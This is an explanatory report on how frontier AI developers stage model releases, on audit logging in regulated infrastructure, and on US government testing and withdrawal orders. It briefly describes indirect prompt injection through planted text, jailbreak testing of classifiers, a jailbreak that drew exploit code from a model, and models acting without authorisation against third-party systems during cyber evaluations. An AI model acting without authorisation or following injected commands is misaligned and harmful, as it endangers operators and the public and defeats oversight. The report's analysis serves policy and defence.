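# Release practices and audit logging for frontier AI in regulated infrastructure

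## Who releases, who operates and who regulates

Release practices are the routines an AI company uses to decide who may use a new model, how soon, and on what terms. Audit logging is the automatic recording of what an AI system does, in enough detail for an outsider to check it afterwards. Both matter in critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, finance, health care and communications. A bank or power company that adopts a new model depends on choices its supplier made months earlier, and may later have to account to a regulator for what the model did. Agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps as well as producing text, now do much of this work. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, observed in May that organisations were increasingly building such systems into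 mission-critical environments.

### The model and the system around it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer builds it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, but conceded that this was too imprecise for regulators to use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead include any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Under this definition, a model stops counting as frontier once it falls more than a year behind, though a hospital may keep using it for years at the same risk to its patients.

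The model is one part of the AI system that a hospital or power company runs. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text, and it cannot open a file or send a message until somebody connects it to software that can. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of five countries, describes an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on a model to interpret their surroundings and reason about them. The system also includes tools, outside data sources and memory. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, adds an orchestration layer, which is software that coordinates the agents, controls which tools they may use and builds in human oversight.

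A developer can test a model thoroughly and still know little about a system that contains it, because the permissions, data and users come from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one of its parts.

### A switching instruction, from developer to regulator

In a hypothetical case, a regional electricity company has to take a stretch of overhead line out of service so that a crew can replace a cracked insulator. Before anyone climbs, a control engineer writes numbered switching instructions covering which switches to open and in what order, where to connect the dead line to earth, and how to restore supply afterwards. A mistake can black out a town or leave the crew working on a live conductor.

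The engineer types the job into the company's agent, which looks up the network diagram and the calendar of planned outages, calculates whether neighbouring lines can carry the extra load, and drafts a list of fourteen steps. The engineer corrects and signs the list before it goes to the people who operate the switches. The agent has no connection to the switches.

That restriction follows official advice. In December 2025, security agencies from several countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment (NSA, 2025). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* sorts uses of AI by the Purdue Model, an established ranking of industrial devices and networks that runs from sensors and actuators at Level 0 to business networks at Levels 4 and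 5. Smaller predictive models already work on the lower levels, where they flag anomalies or forecast when a part will fail. Language models usually sit at the top, where they may work on data exported from the company's control network. Because language models can fabricate plausible but false answers, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

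It is debatable whether using a drafting agent is consistent with that advice. The engineer formally makes the decision, but an engineer who has signed two hundred good drafts may read the next one less closely. The agencies warn that people who over-rely on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and can lose the skill of working without it.

Four organisations stand behind the draft. The developer trained the model and decides who may use it. A cloud host runs the model in its data centres and sells access to it. The electricity company is the operator, the regulated body that uses the model in its own work. An energy regulator licenses the company. (In the vocabulary of the EU AI Act the developer is the "provider" of the model and the operator is the "deployer".)

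| Party | What it decides | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who gets the model and on what terms; when to change or withdraw a version | How it trained and tested the model; the company's requests and the model's answers, as far as the contract allows |
| Cloud host | Which customers it serves; where the model runs; how it secures accounts and connections | Which account sent a request, when, and how large it was; the contents, as far as the contract allows |
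| Electricity company | Whether to use the agent, for which task, with which tools, and who must approve a draft | Its own network, the drafts, the engineers' changes and what happened on the line |
| Energy regulator | The conditions of the company's licence, the records it must keep and the penalties | Whatever the company reports or hands over on request |

Suppose the draft leaves out an earthing point. The developer may know that the model tends to drop items from long lists, but it knows nothing about this line. The company knows the line, but it knows about the model's weakness only if the developer has disclosed it or the company's own tests have revealed it. The host can show that a request went through at 2:02 but can't tell whether the list was correct. The regulator learns of the omission when the company reports it or when somebody gets hurt.

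For this reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell infrastructure operators to clearly define roles and responsibilities with the maker of the AI system, the supplier of the control equipment and any integrator (a firm that assembles the parts into a working system). In the example, an integrator might well have written the agent, which would add a fifth party between the model and the control room.

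The boundary between developer and operator can also blur. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for instance by adding tool use, and exclude companies that only integrate what others have built. The electricity company has given its model a diagram to search and a calculator to run. Most people would still call it an operator, but under this definition its status depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. That interpretation also determines which companies an auditor of frontier AI should examine under their proposal.

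### Release, deployment and the record

A developer releases a system by granting access to it, and an operator deploys the system by putting it to work. Writers on AI policy often use "deployment" for both. In Brundage and colleagues, for example, a company deploys a system when it makes the system available for economically relevant use by its own staff or by outsiders. An operator may take months to go from access to deployment. The electricity company might get access in March, spend the summer comparing the agent's drafts with its engineers' own, and bring the agent into the control room in October, or decide not to use it. During those months the company has to make a readiness assessment, a judgement about whether the system is safe and reliable enough for this task in this setting.

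The company can switch off its own agent without affecting other customers, but a developer that withdraws the model stops every agent that depends on it, including those in control rooms where nobody has written a switching list by hand for a year. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model, gives up the power to withdraw it because anyone can then copy them.

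A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of events in a system. It might show that an agent requested a diagram at 14:02:11 and returned a draft at 14:02:40. An audit trail is a set of logs complete and protected enough for an outsider to reconstruct who or what did something, when, and on whose authority. Suppose an engineer changed step seven of the draft before signing it, and the wrong switch opened. A log of the traffic to and from the model would contain the draft but not the change. To find out who wrote step seven, an investigator would need the draft, the edited list, the engineer's identity and the time of the signature, along with some reason to believe that nobody had altered these records since.

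Running the request again would not settle the matter, because the same request may produce a different list. Engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. The agencies also say that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one. One reason is that even a complete record of the model's input and output may not explain why it left out the earthing point.

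In an audit, by contrast, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The audit trail is one of the records that party would read. This definition comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose own proposal covers only audits of developers. They argue that an audit of a company further down the chain would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the frontier model or system it relies on. If they are right, the electricity company cannot obtain a fully credible audit of its agent on its own, however good its logs are.

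### Error in use and attack from outside

Frontier AI poses two risks to the electricity company. The model behind its switching agent may make a mistake, and other people may use a model to attack the company, which can happen even to a company that has never bought any AI. Anderljung and colleagues considered both risks in 2023, when they wrote of severe harm through misuse or accident, though they judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that dangerous.

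Staged release mainly addresses the threat of attack. The developer gives access to successively larger groups and decides before each expansion whether to go ahead. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and the people who maintain the software, and early access gives the maintainers a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing follows this reasoning, and concern about cyber capability also underlies US Executive Order 14409, which singles out models that pass a classified threshold. The head start helps only if maintainers use it to fix flaws. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that AI could help defence more than offence, provided that defenders find and patch weaknesses more effectively than attackers find and exploit them. An electricity company cannot always patch quickly, because it cannot restart a substation's controls whenever a supplier issues a fix. Even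 a careful staged release does not establish whether the model can do the company's work, such as reading a network diagram.

Readiness rules and logging mainly protect against errors in use. A readiness assessment can keep an unfit agent out of the control room, and logs let the electricity company notice and trace faults in an agent it has deployed. Neither does much to stop an attacker who uses a separate account with the developer, because the developer and the host hold the records of that activity and the electricity company cannot see them.

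Some cases fall into both categories. An agent that searches the web or opens a contractor's document brings outside text into its instructions, and an attacker can hide commands in that text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes this method, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Someone who planted a sentence in a maintenance manual might alter the draft switching instructions without access to a frontier model, and the agent's log would be the natural place to look for evidence of it. In May, the Centre (2026) recommended introducing agents incrementally, limiting them to low-risk tasks, strictly controlling their privileges and keeping people overseeing them, which fits this mixed danger fairly well. Drafting instructions for high-voltage work is hardly low-risk, and the electricity company would have to argue that the engineer's check makes it so.

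In 2026 a further kind of case emerged, involving neither an operator using a model in a service nor a criminal directing one at a target. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that advanced models engaged in unauthorised activity against third parties' systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

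### The Financial Stability Board's letter

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August 2026 it published a letter from its chair, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Bailey called the potential impact of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" that the technology raised for the financial system.

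The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) argues that frontier AI may materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and so undermine confidence across whole markets. If attacks cost less, more people can attempt them, and against smaller targets. In the letter, Bailey also tied the danger to "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The cloud host in the electricity example would fit that description. If one host serves the electricity company, its bank and the local hospital, a successful attack on the host reaches all three.

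In his letter, Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through technology they share. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a legal summary of the letter, lists the ability to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, among the priorities for firms. Bailey also asked governments to take steps to support safe and responsible "model release and deployment", which the Financial Stability Board (2026) presented as a priority. According to Seers, who covered the letter for Reuters, Bailey wrote that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

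The document is short and cautious. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) puts its length at two pages, and Bailey wrote of a potential impact and of what AI may be able to do. The ranking was made for finance. It also applies to electricity and health care to the extent that those sectors run on the same software and rely on the same few suppliers, which they largely do, but a grid operator has to weigh physical hazards that a bank does not. The Board coordinates national authorities and promotes common policies, but it cannot compel anyone to act on the ranking. It said in August that it was looking at what steps it could take within its mandate.

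## How developers widen access to a model in stages

A staged release usually starts with the developer's own staff, then extends to invited testers, selected partners and the paying public. A few developers also go on to publish the model's weights. Each time access widens, the developer learns things it could not have learned from a smaller group, but becomes less able to reverse the decision.

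| Stage | Who has access | What the developer learns | What it can still take back | What should justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | What the model can do, and how it behaves over long pieces of real work | All access, provided the model has stayed inside the company's network | Measurements of dangerous abilities, and monitoring that works |
| Outside testers | Government institutes, security firms and hired attackers, often for a few weeks | Which weaknesses its own staff missed | Accounts, though not what the testers have learned | Repairs to the serious faults, after tests long enough to find them |
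| Selected partners | Named organisations under contract | What skilled people do with the model on real systems | Accounts, though not the lists of flaws that partners have already compiled | Safeguards that hold against strangers, and progress in fixing what the partners found |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone with an account | How often the safeguards fail, and how often they block honest work | Accounts, features or the whole model version | Evidence that harm would stay tolerable with every safeguard removed |
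| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Only what users report or publish | Nothing | There is no later stage |

The last column can be used to judge a developer's decision. Companies tend to phrase their own conditions more loosely. For example, Anthropic made general release of its strongest models in 2026 depend on safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", but gave no figure for that standard.

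The electricity company with the switching agent would normally join at the fourth stage, after the developer has made most of these decisions. The firm that writes its control software might join at the third.

Internal use is the safest stage for most software, but a model that can break into computers may first cause trouble in the developer's own tests, as the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on delaying full internal deployment of a frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Giving a model to several thousand employees is itself a release and deserves a separate decision.

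### Why open weights are final

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no list of who copied them. It can delete the original download page or change the licence, but neither step affects existing copies, and a licence doesn't stop people who are willing to break it.

Publishing a model's weights also leaves most of its safeguards behind. A hosted model typically works alongside classifiers, which are separate AI systems on the developer's or host's computers that read requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. Anyone with the weights can run the main model without these classifiers, and can also retrain it on a modest set of examples until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot see this happen, because the requests no longer pass through its systems. Fewer people benefit when weights are stolen than when they are published, but the effect is otherwise much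 the same.

The permanence of an open-weight release has advantages for operators. A power company that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre can keep using the version it tested, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. The company can also keep sensitive network diagrams on its own premises. These are serious arguments for releasing the weights of moderately capable models. They don't justify releasing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in the company's software, because every attacker would have a permanent copy too.

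### GPT-2 and structured access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fluently. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters, or weights, and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion, citing fear of automated disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and several universities studied whether people found the text credible and whether software could detect it. When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

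OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and could not undo any of the releases. Replication by outsiders also limited what the delay could achieve. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica of the largest version, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes a range of release options from fully closed systems, through staged, hosted and programmable access, to downloadable and fully open systems. This replaced a yes-or-no argument about openness with a choice among degrees, each with a different balance of outside scrutiny and control. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues for one part of that range, in which developers let people use a powerful model through a controlled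 interface without giving them the software. The developer can then restrict harmful uses and prevent users from altering or copying the model. OpenAI had already moved in that direction in 2020 by offering GPT-3 only as an online service. Every programme in the rest of this section is a form of structured access.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as able to surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company offered it to eleven named partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to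 groups that support open-source software.

Three of the flaws show why the company hesitated. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The third was a chain of weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, that let someone with an ordinary user account take full control of the machine. The programs' maintainers had patched all three by the time of the announcement.

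While the partners had early access, Anthropic planned to test and improve its new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, an upcoming version of Opus.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join the programme, with power, water, health care, communications and hardware better represented than before. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing a small group this way is sensible because when a vendor repairs a flaw, every utility that installs the repair is, in principle, rid of it. A water company may therefore benefit without access to the model.

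### One model under two names

On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. It offered two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, went to existing Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned a version for approved biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards left on.

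The split lets a developer serve users at different stages with the same weights and move a user between stages by changing a setting. The arrangement depends on the classifiers. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty, in which people earn money for breaking a system, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards whatever the request. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, some using any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

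In another of its results, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks. Nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers, so the result deserves less weight than it might seem to.

In its expansion notice of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. Seven days later, it called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public version came less than three months after the model was considered too dangerous for any existing safeguard. Good results from the last tests may explain the change, but outsiders could not tell because the company had set no measurable threshold in advance.

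The caution burdens operators in a less visible way. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err towards blocking, and said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share would probably be much higher for an agent that reads a power company's firewall records all day. Such a company might test one model for months and then receive some of its answers from another. It also had to accept 30-day retention of its requests and answers to use either model, and lost access to both for a time when a US government order suspended them in June.

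Anthropic has kept the two-name arrangement. It offers Fable 5.2 to ordinary subscribers and through the large cloud hosts, and Mythos 5.2 to security teams that pass a verification programme (*Claude Fable 5.2*). In most Claude applications, requests that trigger the cyber safeguards go to Opus 4.8, and those that trigger the biology safeguards go to the newer Opus 5. Customers who connect their own software must configure this fallback themselves. If they don't, an agent may be left without an answer halfway through a job.

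### The pause on new general releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by CyberScoop. Amodei gave no end date for the pause, and Fable 5.2 stayed on sale.

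*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguishes the pause on release from other measures in the CEO's essay, which some coverage conflated with it. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable. The pause on release affects operators soonest because it determines which model they can buy, while the other two measures affect the developer's internal work.

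The confidence in June and the doubts in November are consistent, because safeguards that work for one model may be too weak for a stronger one. A developer that discovers this should stop. At least once during Glasswing, the company refused to move to the next stage, which is better evidence than any number of approvals that the stages actually limit access. But the same company found the fault, chose the remedy and will decide when it is good enough.

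### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI approached the same problem from the individual user's side. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, under which security workers could verify their identity and then meet fewer automatic restrictions, while companies could apply for whole teams. It set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. In April, a week after Glasswing began, it said it would widen the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the more closely vetted ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

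Anthropic invited the organisations whose software would do the most damage if it failed, while OpenAI opened its programme to people who could show that they were defenders. An identity check reaches more people, including the lone engineer at a small utility, but it is weak evidence of what someone will do once they have access. Inviting 50 institutions allows closer supervision but excludes nearly everyone else.

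OpenAI lifted restrictions by training a separate, more permissive version of its model, while Anthropic ran the same underlying model and switched classifiers off.

By autumn Anthropic had moved some way towards the application model. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and assigned existing Glasswing members to the Specialized Access tier. Security teams apply for a tier based on the work they do. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes this as a merger of the two schemes and reports that experts still saw fixing bugs, more than finding them, as the bottleneck.

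### What the early access achieved

A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they fix flaws and install the fixes before it ends, so counting the flaws they find measures only the first step.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first progress report, published on 22 May, states that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large part of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

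Outsiders can check very little of this. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners find and repair flaws in their own products privately. Only the open-source part of the work has a public record. Anthropic scanned the open-source projects itself, alongside the partners' work, so the figures below do not show how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners found have been fixed. The May figures come from the company's dashboard, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, and from the progress report. The November figures come from the later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

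| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from about 6% to about 12% in five months, but about 4,450 reports still had no known patch.

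A harsher count appeared a week later in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings and counted 217 with the status "fixed" and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. A further 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while total findings grew by almost 12,000.

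Both 217 and 629 are real counts. Cornelißen traces the difference to definitions: the larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they ever replied to Anthropic, and the smaller is the subset that the ledger marks as fixed. The larger one is the better measure of repair. It does not rescue the programme's record on open-source software, since even on that count roughly seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch. (VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that competes with mass reporting, so neither is a disinterested judge.)

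Garrity also tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence against the claim that the model had found dangerous flaws. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or because attackers still had plenty of easier flaws to use. It also leaves out the thousands of reports whose details are not yet public.

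### Why patching is the bottleneck

Several people have to act on a suspected software flaw before anyone is safer. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that no fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a change that doesn't break anything else, test it and publish it. After that, every organisation that runs the program has to install the new version. A model greatly speeds up the discovery of flaws, but it speeds up these later steps much less.

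Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check the candidates, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966. The firms judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic explains that this rate counts duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also does not cover the candidates that the firms have not reviewed. In October, when there were 29,000 candidates, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that human capacity to validate findings was still limiting the work.

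The company responded by letting maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly, without the independent check. This shifted the backlog to maintainers but did not reduce it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer program used in a vast number of devices, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could account for, the project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Curl's experience may not be typical, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and false reports take up time they could spend on real ones. Some had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down.

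Companies that own the code they scan have patched far more vulnerabilities. In the same May report, Anthropic said that business customers had used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while the open-source effort had 97 patches by that date. The company attributed the difference largely to ownership, since a business repairs its own program with paid staff, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a coordinated disclosure. If that is right, giving a well-staffed vendor early access improves safety more than giving the same findings to a volunteer, however important the volunteer's code is.

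Even when a software maintainer fixes a flaw quickly, the patch reaches a power station late. Suppose that a model finds a flaw in a communications library on 1 May. A security firm confirms it in late June, and the maintainer publishes a fix two weeks later, the average Anthropic gave for serious flaws. The maker of the substation's controllers then spends August building and testing an update, which the electricity company installs during its planned outage in October. The flaw has stayed open for over five months, although everyone acted reasonably. For the last three of those months, attackers could also use the published fix to find the flaw.

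### Who benefits, and for how long

The most obvious objection to staged access is that it is unequal. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. After the June expansion, about 200 had access to Mythos Preview, and a private company had chosen them. A hospital outside the chosen countries, running software from a vendor that wasn't chosen, got nothing directly from the programme. The reply is that wider access to an unguarded model would also have armed attackers, and that repairs to shared software protect people who never joined. This is persuasive for an operating system that updates automatically, but much weaker for old equipment in a rural waterworks, which may never receive the patch.

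A second complaint concerns commercial advantage. The launch partners included three cloud hosts that sell Anthropic's models and one named bank, whose competitors had reason to feel left behind. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Garrity wondered whether the launch was mainly marketing. Anthropic can answer that it gave up general sales of its strongest product for two months, and that it suggested at the outset that an independent body might be better suited to run such work in the medium term.

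Anthropic's later pauses also cost it revenue, although investors did not seem to mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of 30 November. This fits Amodei's (2026) argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices spread through the industry because recruits and customers reward them. The motive for a pause matters less here than who checks the decision, because a company that profits from a reputation for caution still needs somebody else to confirm that the caution is real.

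The hardest objection to answer is that rivals catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By November, according to Lotz, Amodei was describing American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. That is a thin margin compared with the five months in the substation example. Supporters of staging can reply that a few months still help if defenders use them to fix the most important flaws, and that Mozilla's 271 repairs would have been no easier to make after an attack. This argument supports short stages with a repair target, but it gives little support to holding a model back while maintainers' backlogs of reports grow.

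A developer's staged release does not bind its competitors. If one company limits a model to partners for six months but another publishes comparable weights after four, the partners get a four-month head start instead of six. In his essay, Amodei therefore calls for legislation that would subject every frontier developer to risk assessment, testing and auditing.

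## Government testing before release and orders to withdraw

No US federal law requires a developer to show the government a new model before selling it. But in 2026 the government tested several models before release, asked OpenAI to hold back a launch, and issued an order that took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for nearly three weeks.

Federal testing of commercial models was at first based on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the department signed further agreements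 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, does the testing.

In May, President Trump then withdrew a broader order hours before he was due to sign it. Just Security, a site for legal and security commentary, attributes the withdrawal to concern that the order could slow American companies in their race with China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, the only significant change was to cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30.

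### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a testing process. They had to develop a classified benchmark to test models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define this term, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

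The decision belongs to the director of the NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, this access comes before the partner stage, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer that followed every step might wait much longer than 30 days to release the model publicly. The wait could also be very short, since "up to 30 days" could mean two days. The access comes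 with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic had chosen them itself. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for which companies qualify.

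The section's final clause rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This partly reflects legal limits. An article on Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a new law from Congress or existing statutory authority, which the order does not invoke. The clause also covers only "this section" of the order, so it does not affect any powers the government holds under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers within ten days.

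Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the text gives no role to CAISI, which had tested models since the Biden administration. The text mentions the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as one of the officials to consult. Leaving CAISI out makes some sense for a test of hacking ability, which the NSA understands better than anyone in the Commerce Department, but less for judging a developer's safeguards, where CAISI had the experience.

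In its July briefing, the Congressional Research Service said the review could find dangerous abilities earlier, but could miss them if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the window is too short. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

### Access for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

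Section 2 of the order required CISA to issue directives and guidance within 30 days that would, among other things, help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, and it includes covered frontier models among the tools "where appropriate".

The same section also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and prioritize repairs and the distribution of patches. For a small water company, this is probably more useful than access to a model. Such a company may have nobody who can turn a list of suspected flaws into repairs, and its vendors own most of the code. Glasswing's backlog also shows that the shortage of help is in confirming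 and repairing flaws.

Neither provision includes new funding. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that it was unclear how agencies would pay for the wider tools and services. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital that receives nothing has no legal claim.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

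Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. The company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

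The letter did not detail the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the matter to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sold Anthropic's models. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

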